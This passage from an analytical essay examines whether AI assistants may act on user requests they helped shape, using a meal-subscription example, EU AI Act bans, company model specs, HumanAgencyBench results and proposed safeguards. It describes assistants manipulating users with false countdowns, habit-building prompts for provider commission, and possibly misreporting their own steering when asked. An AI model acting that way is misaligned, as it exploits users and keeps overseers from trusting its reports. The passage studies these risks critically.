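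Changed wants are the hardest case, because time away from the influence may not reverse them. If Alice still approved of her new want after a year without her assistant, that would show the want is stable, but not that the assistant was entitled to produce it.

Maya's regret is less likely than her approval to be the assistant's work, because an assistant trained to win orders has no reason to make her regret them. A single regret may still mean only that the curry was bad, or that a friend teased her about the cost. Regret is more informative if it recurs after meals she enjoyed. If she says every Sunday that she wishes she had cooked, and orders again every Monday, she resembles the man who orders wine while wishing he didn't want it. The assistant should then ask her about Monday's order before placing it. Her regret doesn't show that last Monday's order lacked authority, provided the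 assistant had dealt with her honestly and had no reason for doubt at the time. A lack of regret proves very little, as the users who went on believing in conspiracies show.

Maya's provider could learn much more by switching off the prompts for a month and telling her why it had sent them. With the growth and decay figures used above, thirty evenings without prompts would lower her reliance from two-thirds to about 0.14. If she still ordered most nights, the habit would be hers, even though the provider started it for its own profit. If she ordered once a week and felt relieved, her earlier yes had come mostly from the prompts. If she ordered less but missed the reminders, she could switch them back on herself.

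## Whether an AI system could apply any of these tests

A month without prompts would teach the provider a lot about Maya's habit, but her assistant has to respond on the evening she gives the order, and the six views often differ on what it should do. The table assumes that the £65 figure for her takeaways is fair and that the argument about her free evenings leaves out nothing important.

| View | True fact | Argument | £1.33 a day | Evening prompts | False countdown |
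|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear request is enough | Order | Order | Order | Order | Order |
| She must endorse the want | Order | Order | Show her all the prices, then ask | Ask whether she wants to keep eating this way | Tell her the truth, then ask |
| The want must have formed in the right way | Order | Order | If it may have decided her, explain why she saw a daily price | No firm verdict; tell her who started the prompts and why | Tell her the truth, then ask |
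| Manipulation cancels the request | Order, on most definitions | Order, on most definitions | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Void until she confirms it knowing the truth |
| It matters who did the shaping | Order | Order | If the assistant chose the daily price, give her both first | Disclose and ask if the provider sent them; order if a friend did | Ask again the next day if the assistant made it; correct it if the assistant knows it is false; otherwise order |
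| The limit belongs on incentives | Order | Order | Order | Order | Order |

The top and bottom rows are identical only because, under the last view, developers deal with influence during training, before Maya asks for anything.

### What each test needs to know

| Test | What the assistant would have to know | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Clear request | Whether Maya means to give an instruction, and what she thinks it covers | Nearly all of this, by reading the order and asking her |
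| Endorsement | Whether she would stand by the want if she thought about it | Her answer, but not everything that produced the answer |
| Formation history | What caused the want, and how she would have reacted if she had understood the cause | Its own messages, but little of the rest of her life |
| Manipulation | What the shaper did, how it chose its methods and whether they affected her | Its own messages and perhaps a seller's web page, but rarely a friend's motives |
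| Who did the shaping | Who influenced her, who gains, and what the assistant and provider knew | Its own part and the provider's, if somebody kept records |
| Incentives | What training rewarded, and how she would have developed otherwise | Developers know the reward, but nobody can observe the alternative |

Facts about conduct are the easiest to establish, because a log can show whether the assistant displayed a countdown, whether the deadline was false and whether a meal company paid the provider £6. But no log records what Maya would have wanted if nobody had sent her the prompts, because that version of the three months never happened. The assistant could guess, but in the persuasion experiments language models were barely better at predicting changes in individual people's beliefs than guessing the average every time.

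The assistant may find it hard to see even its own conduct. If it keeps no memory between conversations, it can't tell that it has suggested food every evening since spring. The program that places the order may also be separate from the one that made the suggestions.

### When people change their own answers

One apparent shortcut is to ask Maya twice. If her answer changes, perhaps something other than her own judgement produced the first one.

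But people change their answers anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes a study in which people decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 pairs each, over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to prevent recognition. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

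An assistant that took the shortcut of treating every change of mind as a sign of manipulation could be wrong most of the time. Suppose that outside influence decided 50 of every 1,000 orders, and that people would reverse 40% of those orders and 10% of the other 950 if the assistant asked again the next day. That makes 20 reversals of shaped requests and 95 reversals of other requests. Shaped requests would account for only about 17% of the 115 reversals, so the assistant would be wrong about five times in six.

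*Moral Change or Noise?* reports that people in the kidney study were less consistent when they found a pair of patients hard to choose between, when they weighed more factors and, to a modest degree, when they took longer to decide. So a reversal can come from taking a hard choice seriously, and not only from random error. Choosing between imaginary patients is very different from buying dinner, so the reversal rate for meal subscriptions could be higher or lower. An assistant would need to know that rate before it could infer anything from a changed order.

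A steady answer is no better as proof that all is well, since Alice's taste for fast food could be perfectly steady.

### What European law forbids

The European Union has already had to separate persuasion from manipulation in law. Two of the bans in Article 5 of its AI Act concern influence. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

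These bans have applied since February 2025, and the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They predate the newest ban in Article 5, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, but that ban doesn't concern shaped requests.

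Suppose Maya lived in the EU and her own assistant had shown her the false countdown. Giving her false information to hurry her is a deceptive technique. Choosing payday resembles one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on factors including how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. £40 that Maya can stop paying next month would hardly count as significant harm, so her order alone would probably fall outside the ban. The countdown could still be illegal under EU consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm.

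Article 5(1)(b) would not help her much. The vulnerabilities it covers can include being deeply in debt, but they don't include being tired, lonely, or free with money on payday. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

Alice's assistant comes closer to falling under the ban. The European Commission's guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that is meant to encourage healthy living but exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them into unhealthy habits or dangerous exercise. If serious illness is a reasonably likely result and the provider took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though nobody intended the harm. The guidelines also cover a system that learns to manipulate by gaming human feedback or from examples of manipulation in its training data. They cite the 2023 survey by Carroll, Chan and colleagues for the training-data case.

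The law mostly avoids the need to know what happened in Maya's mind. As in consumer law, an authority considers whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it affects. It may examine an individual's case when the manipulation is closely tailored to that person. This standard is easier to apply than any test of how Maya came to want the meals, because experiments can measure an average effect.

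The guidelines also allow influence that people invite. A system that teaches languages with subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it discloses them and the user freely agrees, which fits the earlier conclusion about the smoker who pays a hypnotist.

Both bans apply only to the influence. If a provider breaks the law and Maya then sends the order, Article 5 has no rule on whether the assistant may place it.

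### What companies ask of their models

Company rules have more to offer on that point, because they cover how a model should treat the people it works for.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and the Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The Spec limits a model's influence, since honesty rules out a false countdown and respect for human agency counts against building a habit that Maya never chose. It also limits obedience, since OpenAI sets firm boundaries that no user can override and the word "ordinarily" leaves room for an instruction that is a poor signal. But a model that had helped to produce Maya's order would need to detect on its own that her instruction had become a poor signal.

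Anthropic's constitution for Claude also limits both but is stricter about influence. Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and it should appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude can't direct it to manipulate users against those users' interests, for instance with false urgency, so if the meal seller ran the assistant, it couldn't properly instruct Claude to invent the countdown. The constitution's rule on reliance would also count against the evening prompts if Maya would object to them on reflection.

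The constitution also gives Claude a way to check itself. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to Colburn's idea that a covert influence stops working once the person knows about it, except that here the influencer applies the test. The test can detect only influence that Claude recognises as influence, so it could miss a case like Alice's, where the assistant that soothed her may have thought it was being kind.

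The constitution limits Claude's obedience less when a decision concerns only the user's own life. Claude can voice concerns, but it should generally respect her decision. It would therefore do no more than comment on a shaped order for meals.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, by contrast, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. These provisions limit obedience, since a model can't break the rules just because someone asks it to, but they do little about influence. Maya could have complete control over her assistant, including the power to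 stop it at any moment, and still have no wish to use that power after three months of prompts.

### An attempt at measurement

Written rules don't show how models behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape her future by acting. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, which the researchers narrowed to 500 varied ones. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each reply by deducting points from ten. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, which their developers have since replaced.

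| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Goes along with an unusual value that the user states | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user towards an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
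| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, averaging 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. This is partly because of how that test is scored. The imaginary user cares intensely about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values so that safety rules wouldn't interfere, but the test measures deference to a stated value, whatever its source. A model could therefore get full marks for deferring to a love of palindromes that it had spent a year talking the user into.

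In the test for important decisions, models score well for nearly the opposite behaviour, which is refusing when the user begs them to decide. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's averaged 17.8%. Sturgeon and colleagues observe that xAI's models did well on the behaviours that resemble following instructions, and worst on the two that most require pushing back. Someone who thinks a clear request is enough would rank the developers differently from someone who wants an assistant to check. An average across the six behaviours hides that disagreement, and the researchers discourage using the benchmark as a leaderboard or a training target.

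The results on clarifying questions are more encouraging. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. But the habit of asking before acting can be fragile. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, and its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, including a request to act as a helpful assistant. A provider could accidentally weaken this habit with one line of its own instructions.

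People also disagree about which replies support agency. When 468 people scored 900 of the replies, the agreement between one person's scores and the average of the other people's scores was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The o3 model agreed more closely with the average human score, at 0.58.

The larger gap is that every test is a single message from an imaginary user with no past interactions, so the benchmark can't detect whether a model builds a habit in a user or how it treats a request it helped shape. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend testing longer interactions next.

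### Deciding by what is at stake

An assistant can often act sensibly without settling these questions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Maya would cancel her order if she reconsidered it. Suppose also that waiting a day costs her £5 in inconvenience, and that by the end of the day she will know whether she really wants the meals.

If the order is for a binding contract at £480 a year, acting at once risks 10% of £480, or £48. That is far more than £5, so the assistant should wait and ask again. If the order is for one month at £40, which she can cancel before the next payment, acting at once risks £4. That is less than £5, so the assistant should place the order.

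The general rule is to wait when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that she would withdraw the order, L is what she would lose by it and c is the cost of waiting. For the contract, waiting is worthwhile whenever p is above about 1%. For the single month, p has to exceed 12.5%. One theory of the want might put the chance at 3% and another at 12%, and both would recommend the same thing: wait on the contract and place the monthly order. The size of the loss and the ease of undoing it have settled the matter.

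If people reverse hypothetical choices about kidneys 6 to 20% of the time when nobody is trying to influence them, Maya might well have a 10% chance of reversing her order even without shaping. She would lose the same £480 whether or not her request was shaped, so the assistant can ask her again without accusing anyone of manipulation.

Maya might forget to cancel a subscription. If she forgot for four months, the loss would be £160 and the risk £16. The assistant could place the order and ask her again before the second payment, which gives her tonight's dinner and caps the loss at £40. If a £60 discount on the contract does end at midnight, waiting costs £5 plus a 90% chance of losing a £60 saving she wanted, or £59 in all. That is more than the £48 at risk, so the assistant should ask her tonight and accept the answer. Without such a deadline, waiting would still save £24 on the contract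 for £5, even if a day's thought revealed only half of the mistaken orders.

The method's serious weakness is that it counts only losses the person would come to recognise. Alice would confirm her fast food order if she reconsidered it, so p is close to zero and, under the rule, the system should obey her however bad the diet is for her. Dealing with lasting changes in what someone wants still requires a theory of the want, or a limit on the influence that caused the changes.

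### Judging one's own influence

The calculation also depends on who sets p. The meal company pays the provider a commission of £6 a month, so a year's contract is worth £72 to the provider. The provider could lower p from 10% to 1% without outsiders seeing the change. The risk on the contract would then fall from £48 to £4.80, just below the £5 cost of waiting, and the assistant would place the order at once.

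The same difficulty affects every test in which the assistant has to assess what it did to Maya. Developers who reward an assistant for orders also reward it, in effect, for concluding that her orders are sound. The assistant could give her a wrong answer without lying, because it can learn to mention food when she is tired without being able to explain why, and training may also have shaped what it says if she asks whether it has been steering her. The provider can't solve this simply by having the assistant judge her requests more strictly, since an assistant that can discount her requests could also keep her from cancelling.

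Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to provide. The interface that warned people about a manipulative agent worked well, but it relied on the agent's own plan, which a company with something to hide would not supply. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also raises the possibility of a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people that they can safely keep talking to a manipulative system. So disclosure works best when whoever provides it has little choice about what to include. Maya's assistant could give her a few fixed facts before any order it influenced: how many prompts it sent, who decided to send them, and what the provider earns if she agrees.

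Delay depends less on honesty, because the assistant can apply it without judging whether Maya has been influenced. She could decide in advance that it should wait a day before committing her to anything over £200 that she can't undo. The provider would then have no estimate of influence to adjust. But the assistant should stop prompting her until she has answered, because if it kept praising the meals while she thought it over, it would continue to influence her.

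*Records of influence* would let somebody else check. The assistant could record each suggestion it made, the time, the facts it left out and the payment that depended on the result. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, that logs kept for accountability can themselves become surveillance. A seller could use a full history of when Maya was tired and what she then bought to time the next countdown. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, access that depends on a person's role, and rules that keep routine data for less time than evidence a regulator might need. For Maya, that could mean keeping a detailed record of what the assistant said to her and very little of what she said about her own life.

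Giving her the whole record would probably not help. An early version of the disclosure interface had a panel listing every tactic so far. The 12 people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it, though they did read short labels beneath individual messages. The full record is more useful to an investigator, and the provider must not be able to edit it once it is written.

Independent advice addresses the conflict of interest directly. For example, an English bank sends a wife to a solicitor before she guarantees her husband's debts. The adviser has to be separate, though. A second program from the same provider would serve the same interests, and a friend who uses the same assistant may have picked up the same enthusiasm for the meals. A rival company's assistant might be biased against the meals. Advice also takes time and money, so it makes sense for Maya's savings but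 little sense for a £40 subscription. It is also more likely to correct Maya's beliefs than to change what she has come to want.

An outside auditor can compare many users, which neither Maya nor the assistant can do. Suppose an auditor picks 2,000 people at random before they subscribe and switches off the evening prompts for half of them. Everyone who then subscribes gets a call a day later with the full facts and a list of other services. If 18% of buyers with prompts withdraw, and 10% of buyers without them, the auditor has two figures for p that the provider didn't choose. On the cancellable month, the risk is £7.20 with prompts and £4 without. Waiting still costs £5, so the assistant should ask again before placing the prompted orders and place the others straight away. The auditor still wouldn't know which prompted buyers had a shaped want, but the assistant doesn't need to know that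 to follow the rule.

Such an audit needs more than access to data. Jenkins and colleagues hold that oversight works only if the overseer can understand the situation, has the power and authority to intervene, and has procedures for doing so. They point out that a supervisor may see only the final output of a chain of programs, while another company holds the logs that matter. An auditor whom the provider hires, briefs and can dismiss would meet few of these conditions. A public authority could meet more of them if it can demand the records and order an end to the prompts.

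Counting withdrawals would also miss Alice, who would withdraw nothing. To find out how her assistant had affected her, an auditor would have to follow similar people for a year, some with an assistant that soothed them and some with one that didn't, and compare what they wanted at the end. Even then, somebody would have to decide which assistant had served its users better.
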